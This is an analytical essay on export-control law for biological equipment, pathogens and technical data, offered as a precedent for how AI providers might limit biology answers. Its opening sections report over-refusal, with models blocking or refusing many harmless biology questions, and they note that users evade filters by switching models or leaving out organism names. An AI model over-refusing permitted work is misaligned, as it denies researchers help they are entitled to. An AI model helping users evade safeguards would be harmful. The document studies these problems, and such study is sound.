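# Export controls on technology and technical data as a precedent for restricting biological know-how

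## Why laws on exporting knowledge matter to AI help with biology

Export controls are laws that require a government licence to send certain goods, software or information to certain people or places, or for certain uses. A manufacturer that needs a licence to export a machine for growing dangerous bacteria will often need one to export the instructions for building it. Governments have licensed such knowledge for decades, and companies that offer AI models to the public now face a related decision about which biology questions their models should answer, and for whom.

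Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released its model Fable 5 in 2026 with almost every biology question blocked. A classifier, meaning a smaller AI system that screens requests, sent those questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why. The company's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a weapon maker abilities they could find nowhere else, and harmful work in biology often looks like useful work. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, first isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. An update in August 2026 cut the number of diverted requests by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional biologists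 still could not use the model for much of their work.

Broad blocking can also deny help to legitimate researchers, and some have complained. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, a scientist who blogs at bede.im (2026) describes asking several models to look into a method for removing human cells from clinical samples, which makes the DNA of any microbes in them easier to read. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, all answered. The blogger's colleague Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, marked the answers and gave the best two 85%. This was one question marked by one person, but in broader tests Opus 5.5 also failed to answer many harmless questions. For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had experts write 542 test prompts, some that a model should refuse to answer for the general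 public and some that it should always answer. Their organisation, the biosecurity group SecureBio, now repeats the test regularly. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that in early November 2026 Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts and answered only 56.7% of the harmless ones, up from 37.3% a week before. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company xAI, answered nearly all the harmless prompts but failed to refuse about a fifth of the hazardous ones.

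A provider could draw a finer line by organism, refusing any request that mentions a pathogen on an official list of dangerous ones. This rule is easy to run and explain, but it would block many questions about anthrax from students, patients and doctors. It would also miss requests for help with a dangerous step that leave out the organism's name, which is why Marshall and colleagues deliberately disguised the organism in some of their prompts.

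The alternative is to sort requests by activity, such as designing an organism, producing it in quantity, or troubleshooting a process that has gone wrong. *BioTIER* largely does this. Its top tier covers narrow topics such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens, and its second covers general methods of virus engineering that Marshall and colleagues would open to verified researchers. The presence of a listed organism is only a secondary tag. The application form for OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* also describes approved uses by kind of work, including vaccine development, diagnostics and biosafety. Sorting by activity does not remove the difficulty Anthropic described, because a vaccine maker and a weapon maker may both need to grow the pathogen. Requests also have to be sorted by who is asking or why.

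Export law is a precedent because officials have had to combine these same considerations. The rules control "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, so coverage depends on the activity the information is needed for. Officials then decide whether to grant a licence based on the recipient and the intended use. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) names the export controls of the Australia Group, an arrangement among states described below, as a partial model for governing AI in biology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites as a precedent for restricting AI research the US rule under which disclosing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to AI models directly, briefly requiring a licence before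 any foreign person could receive two of Anthropic's models (*Sovereign by necessity*, 2026).

### Licences, control lists and dual-use items

A licence is a government's permission for a particular transfer. The exporter's application states what it wants to send, to whom and for what purpose, and officials approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. The Australia Group describes licensing as a way of monitoring trade, with officials denying an export only if they have a particular concern that the buyer will divert it to weapons.

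*20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005), a history that Romania's National Agency for Export Controls published with the Group's help, reprints the Group's guidelines on what officials should weigh. Officials look at whether any party to the deal has a record of clandestine buying, and at the recipient country's chemical and biological capabilities. They also ask whether the stated use is plausible for this buyer, whether another government has turned the buyer down before, and whether the buyer can store the item securely. An AI provider that answers a stranger within seconds knows almost none of this. OpenAI and Anthropic try to collect some of it in advance through vetted-access schemes for biologists. OpenAI, for example, asks applicants for proof of identity, an institutional affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission.

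A control list is the published list of items that need a licence. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology, so information is on the same list as the equipment it concerns. Each entry on the US list of dual-use items has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Exporters can look up an entry before they act, which is a large practical advantage over a rule that just forbids "dangerous" transfers.

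States have two main reasons for controlling information as well as goods. The first is that controls on goods alone are easy to evade. A government that cannot buy a piece of equipment may be able to build it, in any quantity, if someone sends the drawings and explains the difficult parts. People can also share knowledge across borders without going through customs, by email, by phone or during an engineer's visit. Australia Group participants call this intangible technology transfer. Their chair listed it among the Group's difficult issues in 2005, and participants have discussed it again at recent meetings.

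The second reason is competitive. The U.S. Code directs the president to protect American technological advances by prohibiting unauthorised transfers to foreign persons, and it lists preserving US military superiority as one purpose of control. This motive explains much about how US export law is designed, including why the recipient's nationality matters. It is much less relevant to whether an AI model should help a given person grow a pathogen, so it is worth separating from the first motive when using the law as a precedent.

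Most biological equipment and organisms on the lists are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and weapons uses. A fermenter, a vessel for growing microorganisms under controlled conditions, can produce a vaccine or a weapons agent. Military items are those designed or adapted for military purposes, and US law handles them under a separate statute with a separate list. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) makes this distinction between defence articles and dual-use goods and technology. The military category is small in biology and includes, for instance, agents modified to cause more casualties.

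### The Australia Group

In early 1984, United Nations investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had bought at least some of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Several countries responded by requiring licences for certain chemicals. Their rules differed, and according to the Australia Group's *History*, buyers soon tried to exploit the differences. Australia proposed that the countries align their controls, and 15 of them met with the European Commission in Brussels in June 1985.

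AI companies have a version of the same problem. Marshall and colleagues warn of "safeguard arbitrage", in which a user who is refused by one model asks another that will answer. The Australia Group's remedy for exports, besides common lists, is a "no undercut" policy. If one participant has refused an application on weapons grounds, the others agree to consult it before approving an essentially identical one. AI providers do not have to consult one another before answering a question that a competitor's model has refused.

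In the early 1990s, evidence that weapons programmes were obtaining dual-use biological materials led the Australia Group's participants to extend their controls to biology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Australia Group (AG)* dates the first lists of biological organisms and equipment to 1991. The Group now keeps five common control lists. Two cover chemical weapons ingredients and chemical manufacturing equipment. The other three cover human and animal pathogens and toxins, plant pathogens, and dual-use biological equipment and its related technology and software.

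The Australia Group has grown to 42 countries and the European Union. India, the newest participant, joined in 2018, and China and Russia do not take part. The Group is informal, with no treaty, and decides by consensus. According to the Australia Group's *Introduction*, its participants take on no legally binding obligations. A listing has legal effect only once a government puts it into national law. Governments outside the Group can do this too, and Kazakhstan announced in 2015 that it would follow the guidelines and lists without joining.

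The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and its Article III forbids parties to help anyone else acquire them. The convention does not specify which organisms or machines call for caution, but the Group's lists do so for the states that use them. The lists have also become a guide for governments carrying out UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which since 2004 has obliged every country to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups.

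Some states outside the Group think its controls conflict with Article X of the same treaty, which promises the "fullest possible" exchange of technology for peaceful purposes. Countries in the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing states, argue that they already gave up biological weapons by joining the convention and should not face a further barrier from a self-selected club. Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* reports this objection and the participants' reply that the Group complements the convention and serves the same goals. The reply is right about Article III but does not fully answer the objection about Article X. The guidelines promise not to impede trade or cooperation that "could not contribute" to weapons activities, but very little advanced biotechnology fits that description. In practice, protection for peaceful science depends on officials'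 willingness to grant licences.

### The two US regimes and the route into EU law

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are binding US law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and administers them under the Export Control Reform Act, which took effect in August 2018. Before then, the regulations relied on a 1977 statute on emergency economic powers. *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, lists the wish for a permanent legal basis among the motives for the change. The EAR mainly cover commercial and dual-use items, but also some less sensitive military ones.

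In the 2018 Act's statement of policy, Congress allowed export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy. It also acknowledged that controls imposed by one country alone are generally less effective when foreign suppliers offer the same item widely. An AI company's refusals have the same weakness when users turn to a freely downloadable foreign model.

The Act also directs the government to coordinate its controls with multilateral regimes, so when Australia Group participants agree on a change, the Bureau of Industry and Security amends the US list to match. The European Commission similarly updates the annex of controlled items in the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation. The annex applies directly in every member state, and national authorities decide on licences. The US and EU lists share much of their numbering. In both, entry 1C351 covers human and animal pathogens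 and toxins, and entry 2B352 covers biological equipment, including fermenters.

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) govern military items on the US Munitions List. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers the regulations under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Like the EAR, the ITAR are binding and cover information as well as hardware. The ITAR's term for controlled information is "technical data". A wilful breach of either set of regulations is a crime.

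### Five sample requests

The following sections use five requests to an AI model as examples, and each section on the law applies one legal test to them. "Listed" and "controlled" mean that the organism or machine appears on a dual-use control list.

- Request A: summarise published papers on how a listed virus spreads.
- Request B: explain a company's unpublished process for growing a listed bacterium.
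- Request C: fix a failing fermentation. The user names no organism.
- Request D: explain how to operate and repair a controlled fermenter that the user's laboratory bought lawfully.
- Request E: answer a routine laboratory question from a user who has said that they want a weapon.

A filter that looked only for the names of dangerous organisms would block A and B but allow C and D. It would also allow E, unless the routine question included a listed name. Few people would choose that result, since A asks for a summary of information found in any library, while E comes from the only user who has stated a harmful purpose.

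## Controlled "technology": knowledge about developing, producing or using listed items

Export law controls knowledge about particular activities involving listed items, rather than biology as a subject. *Definitions of Terms*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) glossary for the EAR, defines "technology" as the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, or to operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish it. The information can take any form, including a blueprint, a manual, a conversation, or what a visitor learns by looking at a machine.

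This definition includes even a brewer's notes on yeast. Most technology in this sense needs no licence, because the list-based rules restrict it only if a control list entry covers that kind of information about that item.

The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) defines technology similarly, as specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The definition covers documents and "technical assistance", such as training, consulting and passing on working knowledge. Participating governments agree to control technology "directly associated with" listed pathogens, toxins and equipment, but only as far as their national law permits. The Group exempts information in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information that a patent application must disclose.

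### Development, production and use

BIS defines "development" as every stage before serial production, including design, design research, prototypes and pilot production schemes. "Production" runs from product engineering and manufacture to assembly, inspection and testing. These engineering terms suit a fermenter, which engineers design and a factory builds, better than they suit a bacterium, and the glossary has no biological version. The natural reading is that altering an organism, or working out how to make it, is development, and that growing it in quantity is production. The exact boundary matters little for pathogens, because a single US entry covers both activities.

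"Use" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. It means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Because the definition joins these six elements with "and", a control list entry that has only the word "use" applies only to information that covers all of them. A manual that explains how to run and maintain a machine, but not how to overhaul or refurbish it, is not "use" technology.

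Other parts of the rules support this reading. The definition of technology lists "use" and then each of the six elements separately, which would be pointless if any one of them already amounted to "use". BIS can control a single element by naming it in an entry, and a glossary note confirms that such an entry covers only the elements it names. Entry 1E607, which concerns tear gases and materials for detecting chemical warfare agents, among other things, lists the elements separately and joins them with "or", so a repair guide on its own can fall under it.

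The Australia Group's definition of "use" has the same six elements but joins them with "or". A government that copied this wording into its law would control an operating manual for a listed fermenter, while the US entry for the same machine would not cover it. Most questions laboratories ask about their own equipment concern one or two elements, so the difference in wording affects a large share of ordinary technical advice.

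### The biological entries

In an ECCN, the letter B marks production equipment, C materials, D software and E technology. An exporter who wants to send information looks for an E entry that covers both the item and the activity. *The Commerce Control List*, as published on the US government's eCFR site, has separate technology entries for biological materials and biological equipment.

| Item | Development | Production | Use | Disposal |
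|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and animal pathogens, and toxins (1C351) | 1E001 | 1E001 | No entry | 1E351 |
| Genetic elements and genetically modified organisms (1C353) | 1E001 | 1E001 | No entry | 1E351 |
| Biological equipment (2B352) | 2E001 | 2E002 | 2E301 | No entry |

Technology is controlled only if it concerns both a listed item and a covered activity. The controls don't apply when a doctor asks how to treat anthrax, because the question is about a listed bacterium but not about developing or producing it. They also don't apply when a brewer asks how to scale up a fermentation, which is a question about production, because the yeast is unlisted.

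Entry 1C351 has 58 numbered lines for viruses on the Australia Group's list and one for a virus that only the US controls. It also has 22 lines for bacteria, 22 for toxins and two for fungi. It covers any quantity of isolated live cultures, including weakened strains, and of isolated toxins. It excludes vaccines, which have a separate entry with lighter controls.

Entry 1C353 extends the controls to genetic material from the organisms in 1C351 and from listed plant pathogens, and to modified organisms that contain it. For viruses, any gene specific to a listed virus is controlled. For bacteria and fungi, the gene must also be a significant hazard in itself or be able to "endow or enhance pathogenicity", meaning that adding it to another organism would probably make that organism more effective for deliberately causing disease or death. This entry comes closer than 1C351 to controlling biological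 material by what it does, although the gene must still come from a listed organism.

The technology entry for both groups is 1E001, which covers development and production. It does not cover "use", a term that fits organisms poorly because it refers to activities such as installation and overhaul. Much ordinary knowledge about dangerous pathogens is therefore outside the entry, including how to diagnose and treat the diseases they cause. The entry also excludes information about releasing an agent, which a weapon maker would want. The equipment entries cover part of that gap, because the Australia Group's list includes certain spraying systems for aircraft. The US military list and the end-use controls cover more of it.

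Entry 1E351 covers technology for disposing of listed organisms, toxins and genetic elements. BIS needed a separate entry to control disposal because it is not part of development, production or use as BIS defines them. The control is surprising, because safe disposal is a biosafety task and doing it badly endangers a laboratory's neighbours. The entry also shows that the activities in the grid are not ranked by danger. Sharing an unpublished method for destroying a listed organism with a biosafety officer abroad may require a licence, but sharing an unpublished method for diagnosing the disease does not.

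The controls cover technology for equipment most fully. Entry 2B352 includes high-containment laboratories, fermenters and DNA synthesisers. Technology for developing this equipment falls under 2E001, technology for producing it under 2E002, and technology for using it under 2E301. Because 2E301 contains the word "use" without qualification, it applies only to information that covers all six elements of "use". 2E001 also covers technology for developing one kind of software, which can design functional genetic elements from sequence data and build them on a listed synthesiser.

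Whether an exporter needs a licence for a listed item depends on the destination, because each entry refers to a column in a chart of countries. Until December 2023, listed pathogens and toxins needed a licence for every destination, according to the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal of rules. BIS then relaxed this rule as part of a package that eased trade with allies and partners, though ricin and saxitoxin are still in a stricter column. The same culture, or the same unpublished method for growing it, may now need a licence for one country but not for another.

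### The "required" test

The technology entries cover only part of what a person needs to know to make a listed item. They refer to the General Technology Note, which limits control to technology "required" to develop, produce or use the item. BIS defines "required" technology as only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions".

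The glossary explains the test with a product that the list covers only if it operates at 400 MHz or above. Production methods A, B and C together yield a product that reaches 399 MHz, and adding D and E raises this to 400 MHz or more. Only D and E are "required", so the control on this product does not cover A, B and C, although nobody could make the product without them. D and E remain "required" even if other products also use them.

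The same reasoning applies to fermenters. The Australia Group lists fermenters that hold at least 20 litres and can grow microorganisms without releasing aerosols. Anyone who builds a tank needs to know how to weld steel, so that knowledge corresponds to A, B and C. Information specifically responsible for containing aerosols in a vessel of that size corresponds to D and E.

Most pathogen entries have no performance threshold, because a culture either belongs to the listed species or does not. Under a BIS note to the definition of "required", if an entry has no technical parameters, its "characteristics" and "functions" are those in a standard dictionary's definition of the item. The note gives the example of an entry for aircraft specially designed for military use. Any technology peculiar to making an aircraft "for military use" counts as "required", however minor it is.

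By analogy, the controlled characteristic of the anthrax bacterium is its species, so information is "required" if it is peculiar to producing that species and not a harmless relative. This rightly excludes general microbiology, such as sterile technique. But unlike in the aircraft example, ordinary methods may be enough to produce the listed item, leaving nothing that corresponds to technologies D and E. On a strict reading, entry 1E001 would then cover no production technology for that organism, which can hardly be its purpose. On a loose reading, any instructions for growing a listed organism are required because the result is a listed organism, and the test excludes almost nothing. The definition does not settle which reading is correct. A cautious exporter would adopt a workable compromise and treat a protocol written for the organism as controlled and general methods as uncontrolled.

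The test also depends on how distinctive information is, not how dangerous it is. General skill in processing biological material may help a weapon maker more than a detail that applies to one species, but only the species-specific detail is "peculiarly responsible" for a listed item.

The test works better where an entry describes a biological property. For example, the list covers highly pathogenic avian influenza viruses and defines them mainly by their results in standard tests on chickens. Information about what gives a strain that property would be "required" in the same sense as methods D and E, as would information about how a listed gene enhances another organism's ability to cause disease. For these entries, the distinctive information is often also the dangerous information, so the test suits information about altering pathogens better than information about growing them.

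### Know-how for other goods, and the information that comes with a sale

Under the General Technology Note, part of BIS's *General Technology and Software Notes*, technology that is required for a controlled product stays controlled even if the recipient will apply it to a product with lighter controls. A supplier therefore can't avoid a control by describing its know-how as help with something harmless. The rule is needed because an engineer who knows how to build the aerosol containment of a 20-litre fermenter can build a listed fermenter, even if the contract covers only a 15-litre model.

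The rule is awkward for vaccine makers. Entry 1E001 does not cover technology for making vaccines, because it excludes the separate entry that lists them. But a company that makes a live vaccine may have its own method for growing the pathogen in bulk. Entry 1E001 still covers that method to the extent that it is required for producing the listed organism, even if the foreign partner wants only to make the vaccine. The same is true for weakened strains, which 1C351 also covers. The list therefore puts vaccine makers and weapon makers in the same category, and only the licensing decision distinguishes between them.

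Under an Australia Group rule, a government that approves the export of a piece of listed equipment also allows the seller to give that buyer the minimum technology needed to install, operate, maintain or repair it. The buyer needs this information to use the equipment, and requiring a second licence for it would add work without adding much security.

The US version is a licence exception, meaning a standing permission to export without applying for a licence. It covers the minimum technology necessary to install, operate, maintain or repair a product that the exporter sends under a licence or another exception. BIS excludes development and production technology from this minimum, and allows "use" technology only as far as the buyer needs it to use the product safely and efficiently. Neither version mentions overhaul or refurbishing, the elements of "use" closest to rebuilding the product.

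The rule matters less in the United States than the Australia Group's version does elsewhere. An American company that sends only operating and repair instructions for a listed fermenter does not need the exception, because instructions covering just two of the six elements do not count as "use" technology. In a country that follows the Group's "or", the same instructions are controlled, and the rule allows the seller to provide them. The Group's version also applies only to equipment, so approval to send a culture of a listed bacterium does not automatically authorise the sender to explain how to produce more of it.

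### How items join the list

Because the grid starts from listed items, the choice of items determines most of what follows. The Australia Group has published four factors that participants consider when they add, change or remove an item:

- whether anyone has used, developed, sought or acquired it for chemical or biological weapons;
- whether it has significant potential for such use;
- whether controlling it would hinder the spread, development, production or use of these weapons; and
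- whether governments could implement and enforce the control in practice, in economic and administrative terms.

The first two factors concern the danger of the item, and the other two concern the effect of controlling it. A dangerous item can therefore stay off the list, for example because every supplier in the world sells it and a licence requirement would hinder nobody. The Group describes the factors as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. It gives them no weights and sets no minimum score, so they organise a discussion among experts but do not decide its outcome.

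The Group also has a weaker measure than listing. Its equipment list ends with items for "awareness raising guidelines" to industry, which need no licence under the common list but which its experts think suppliers should watch. One is fermenters of less than 20 litres, especially in combined orders or in designs that link several vessels into one system. The experts evidently expected that a buyer might avoid the threshold by ordering several machines just below it. Lowering the threshold would have covered those orders, but it would also have required licences for much ordinary laboratory equipment.

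Once an item joins the US list, the technology entries usually cover knowledge about it without any further decision. In a December 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024), BIS gave neosaxitoxin, a toxin on the Australia Group's list, its own line in 1C351. Entry 1E001 covers development and production technology for everything in 1C351, so it now also covers unpublished know-how for making neosaxitoxin. This is efficient, but nobody has to ask whether the knowledge, as distinct from the toxin, meets the four factors. The Group's factors apply only to technology "related" to equipment, not to knowledge as an item in its own right.

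The same rule revised the entry on centrifugal separators, whose technology had changed since BIS wrote the original controls. The Australia Group's list now has a separate line for separators with disposable parts. A control that describes a machine by its features needs updates like these because manufacturers can change the features without changing what the machine does.

### The 2025 rule on laboratory instruments

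In January 2025 the US government applied export controls to laboratory equipment that does not produce or spread a pathogen. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025) announced controls on high-parameter flow cytometers, which measure many features of individual cells, and on a type of mass spectrometer for studying proteins. According to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing, *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (2025), the rule moved these instruments from a lightly controlled entry to a much stricter new one, 3A069. The new entry excludes medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved and some that are exempt from approval.

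According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS was concerned that the instruments can quickly produce large, detailed biological datasets, which a country could use to train AI systems for military purposes. Examples include human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, new synthetic materials and possibly biological weapons.

A second new entry, 3E069, covers the technology required to develop or produce the instruments, but not the technology for using them. A foreign company would need a licensed transfer to learn an American manufacturer's unpublished design methods. A foreign laboratory that already owns a cytometer, however, could learn how to run it, collect data and train a model on the results without receiving anything that falls under 3E069. The rule therefore restricts the supply of instruments and other countries' ability to build their own, but not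 the use of instruments to produce AI training data, which was what worried BIS. This may still slow a rival programme, but it controls training data only indirectly and does nothing about datasets that laboratories have already produced.

The new entries also differ from the older biological ones in their purpose. BIS controls the instruments for reasons of national security, regional stability and anti-terrorism, whereas it controls pathogens and fermenters because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons. The instruments are not on the Australia Group's equipment list of October 2025, so its participants have not agreed to license them. A buyer refused by an American supplier may therefore be able to buy the instrument from another country, which is the usual weakness of unilateral controls.

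The rule took effect on 16 January 2025 as an interim final rule, which binds exporters until the agency amends or withdraws it. Comments were open until 17 March.

### Requests B, C and D

Request B, for an explanation of a company's unpublished process for growing a listed bacterium, clearly falls within the grid. The item is in 1C351, the activity is production and the technology entry is 1E001. Under the "required" test, the parts of the process that the company worked out for this organism are the most likely to be controlled, while its general advice on running a clean production line is not. A company's process document will usually mix the two, and separating them takes expertise, so an exporter would probably treat the whole document as controlled. Whether the exporter then needs a licence depends on the destination.

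Request C, to fix a failing fermentation, specifies an activity but no item. No entry applies if the vessel contains yeast, but if it contains a listed bacterium, the advice might be production technology under 1E001, provided it is peculiar to that organism. Common faults such as contamination or poor mixing also affect harmless cultures, so advice on them would fail the "required" test even if the user had named a listed species. Applying a rule that depends on the item requires knowing what the item is. Exporters usually know because they have a customer and a contract, but a person answering an anonymous question about a fermentation often does not.

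Request D is for an explanation of how to operate and repair a controlled fermenter. 2E301 does not cover this explanation, because operation and repair are only two of the elements of "use" under the EAR, and the entry requires all six elements. Under the Australia Group's wording, the explanation would count as controlled technology. But if a government approved the export of the fermenter to this laboratory, that approval also covers the minimum information needed to operate and repair it.

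The answer to D changes if the laboratory then asks how to enlarge the vessel or improve its containment. BIS treats a modified design as a new item, and information about the modification as technology for developing or producing it. If the modified fermenter meets the threshold in 2B352, the required information falls under 2E001 or 2E002, and the minimum-information rule no longer applies. If the laboratory instead asks how to grow a listed bacterium in the fermenter, the question is about producing the organism, and 1E001 applies.

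On these three requests as written, the grid gives the same results as a filter for the names of dangerous organisms. The results differ once the questions vary. For example, the filter would block the doctor's question about anthrax and miss the request to redesign a fermenter.

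## Military technical data, and help given for a weapons purpose

The dual-use list covers the anthrax bacterium as a species, but the US Munitions List covers it only if someone has altered or processed it in a way that would make it a better weapon. Unpublished information about how to make such an agent is "technical data" under the ITAR, and an exporter needs permission from the State Department instead of the Commerce Department.

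Both lists define their controls by reference to an item, but other US rules control the help that one person gives another. Some of these rules apply even if the helper shares only information that is already public. They are relevant to AI because much of the help a model gives consists of applying public knowledge to a user's own problem.

### Technical data

The ITAR's definition, in the eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data*, covers information required for any of ten activities involving a defence article, including design, production, operation, repair and testing. One of these activities is enough, unlike under the EAR's definition of "use". The ITAR's definition also includes classified information about defence articles, and information about inventions that the government has ordered kept secret.

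The definition excludes public-domain information, basic marketing descriptions, and general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach. A lecture on how bacteria grow is therefore not technical data, even though a weapons scientist would need to know its content.

### Biological agents on the military list

Category XIV of the Munitions List covers chemical and biological agents and associated equipment. Under the current text in the eCFR, a biological agent can qualify because it has been genetically modified or physically processed.

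The rule on genetic modification applies to 12 named agents, including the anthrax and plague bacteria and the Ebola and smallpox viruses. It covers only changes that nobody has observed in nature and that have a known or reasonably expected military advantage, such as helping the agent survive in the open or overcome detection, protective equipment, immunity or standard medical treatment. The State Department proposed this approach in 2015, in the Federal Register's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*. The proposal started from the "Tier 1" select agents, which the US government considers most open to deliberate misuse, and controlled only those with specific capabilities.

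The rule on physical processing is broader because it applies to any pathogen, toxin or genetic element in the corresponding dual-use entries. Category XIV covers the material if it has been prepared in one of several listed forms and the preparation is expected to make it more persistent, easier to spread or harder to defend against. A natural strain can therefore become a military item without any change to its genes.

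The same species can therefore fall under either regime. An ordinary laboratory culture of the anthrax bacterium is in dual-use entry 1C351, and so is unaltered smallpox virus, despite its danger. If researchers make the anthrax bacterium resistant to standard treatment, the altered strain moves to Category XIV, along with any unpublished information about how to make it. A strain shown to be too weak to cause disease is outside Category XIV, but 1C351 still covers it.

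Whether a modified biological agent counts as a military item depends on the expected effect of the change, not the motive for it. A scientist who alters a plague strain to find out why a treatment fails could therefore create a military item. The category's rule for unnamed chemical agents is closer to a test of purpose. It covers agents "adapted for use in war", meaning those that someone modified or selected in order to cause more casualties or damage.

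Purpose affects the biological part of Category XIV mainly through funding. The category includes several vaccines, including one against plague, if they were funded only by a Defense Department contract. It also covers countermeasures being developed with the department's funding, unless the contract identifies them as meant for both civil and military use. Vaccines and protective masks are on the military list because of their role in defence, so the list does not rank items by how much harm they could do.

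Category XIV also covers equipment specially designed to spread its agents, and unpublished instructions for operating that equipment are technical data. The category therefore controls some of the information about releasing an agent that the dual-use pathogen entries leave out.

### Exemptions for allied countries

Several ITAR exemptions let American companies work with close allies without a licence for each transfer, but they are of little use for biological agents. One lets Americans maintain military equipment belonging to NATO countries, Australia, Japan or Sweden, and train those countries' staff to maintain it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Agreements, Off-Shore Procurement, and Other Defense Services* excludes the biological agents in Category XIV from this exemption.

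A broader exemption, in force since 2024, covers trade among approved organisations in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the Federal Register (2024), it does not cover items on a separate exclusion list or the manufacture abroad of "significant military equipment". The biological agents in Category XIV have that status. An American company would therefore need State's approval to help a British partner manufacture one of these agents, even if State had already approved the partner for other work. State must also notify Congress before it approves such an agreement, and then normally wait at least 15 days for a NATO country or another close ally and 30 days for any other country.

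These exclusions probably exist because the exemptions are meant to support allied armed forces, and no ally has a lawful arsenal of biological weapons. The maintenance exemption, for example, applies to equipment in a government's inventory, such as aircraft. An allied laboratory may still have a good reason to study a modified agent, such as testing a vaccine. Even if it is an approved trusted partner and can receive much of the military list under the exemptions, it needs a license for this work, which State can grant case by case.

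### Information and assistance

Controls on assistance, unlike controls on information, depend on what a person helps someone else do rather than on what the person reveals. A consultant can help a laboratory solve a problem by choosing among published methods, noticing a mistake or telling the staff what to try next. The laboratory may already own every book the consultant relies on and still be unable to solve the problem alone.

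Four US rules deal with assistance or with the purpose of a transfer:

| Rule | What triggers it | What the helper must know | Can public information be part of a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence service (ITAR, 22 CFR 120.32) | Helping a foreign person with a military item, or training a foreign force | Nothing about the recipient's intent | Yes |
| End-use rule (EAR, 744.4) | Exporting anything subject to the EAR for a chemical or biological weapon | That the recipient will use it for the weapon | Not by itself |
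| Support by US persons (EAR, 744.6) | Supporting a weapons programme through a service, contract or job, among other ways | That the work may assist or benefit the programme | Yes |
| Nuclear assistance (10 CFR Part 810) | Helping with a listed nuclear activity abroad | Nothing about the recipient's intent | No |

### Defence services under the ITAR

The eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service* defines a defence service as helping a foreign person to design, produce, repair, operate or use a defence article, among other activities. The help can include training and can be given in the United States or abroad. Supplying technical data also counts, as does military training of foreign forces, even by correspondence course.

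The definition does not depend on knowledge or intent. An American consultant who believes a foreign client is doing purely defensive work on a Category XIV agent still needs the State Department's approval, although failing to get it is a crime only if the failure is wilful.

The Code of Federal Regulations requires Americans to get approval before providing a defence service, even if all the information they rely on is in the public domain. This long-standing rule was already in the Code's *ITAR Part 124* in 2012. Brown University's *Defense Services* warns staff that even sharing the results of fundamental research can be a defence service if the results are used to train or aid a foreign military unit.

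State usually approves a whole project instead of each exchange. The parties submit an agreement that describes the assistance, the items, the countries and the duration. Once State approves it, they can generally provide that assistance without further licences. Basic training in operating and maintaining a military item needs no agreement if the recipient obtained the item lawfully, but more advanced maintenance training does. The EAR has a similar exception for the minimum information that comes with a sale.

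The rule still depends on a list. Helping a foreign laboratory grow an ordinary listed bacterium is not a defence service merely because the bacterium is dangerous. That help could become a defence service if it were a step towards developing a Category XIV agent. The rule also does not cover help that one American gives another.

In July 2024, State proposed a new definition in the Federal Register, along with plans to cover some intelligence-related assistance. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reported in September 2025 that a final rule was still planned. The existing definition remained in force in June 2026.

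### The EAR's end-use rule

The Commerce Department's rules depend directly on purpose. BIS's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* requires exporters to have a licence to send any item subject to the EAR, listed or not, if they know the recipient will use it in activities such as developing, producing, stockpiling or maintaining a chemical or biological weapon. Because "items" include technology, an exporter would need a licence to send an unpublished repair manual for a small, unlisted fermenter if they knew the fermenter was producing a weapons agent.

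The rule applies to every country, and none of the EAR's licence exceptions overrides it. BIS considers applications case by case and refuses any export that would make a "material contribution" to a weapon. It weighs the significance of the export, the importing country's non-proliferation record and any assurances against misuse. Few exporters are likely to apply for a licence to supply a biological weapons programme, so the requirement is close to a ban in practice.

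BIS defines knowledge to include "reason to know" as well as certainty. An exporter without such knowledge may still need a licence if BIS has sent an is-informed letter about the transfer.

The main limit on section 744.4 is that it applies only to items "subject to the EAR", which published information is not. A person who sends a weapons programme a published paper and does nothing else has therefore not exported anything the section covers.

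### Support by US persons

BIS closes much of that gap with a separate rule about people's activities. The eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* forbids US persons from supporting, without a licence, the design, development, production or maintenance of chemical or biological weapons. "US persons" include American companies, anyone physically in the United States, and citizens and permanent residents abroad.

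"Support" includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist or benefit the weapons work. BIS's examples include buying, storing, financing and transporting goods. A bookkeeper who knowingly works for a biological weapons programme therefore needs a licence, even though no control list covers bookkeeping.

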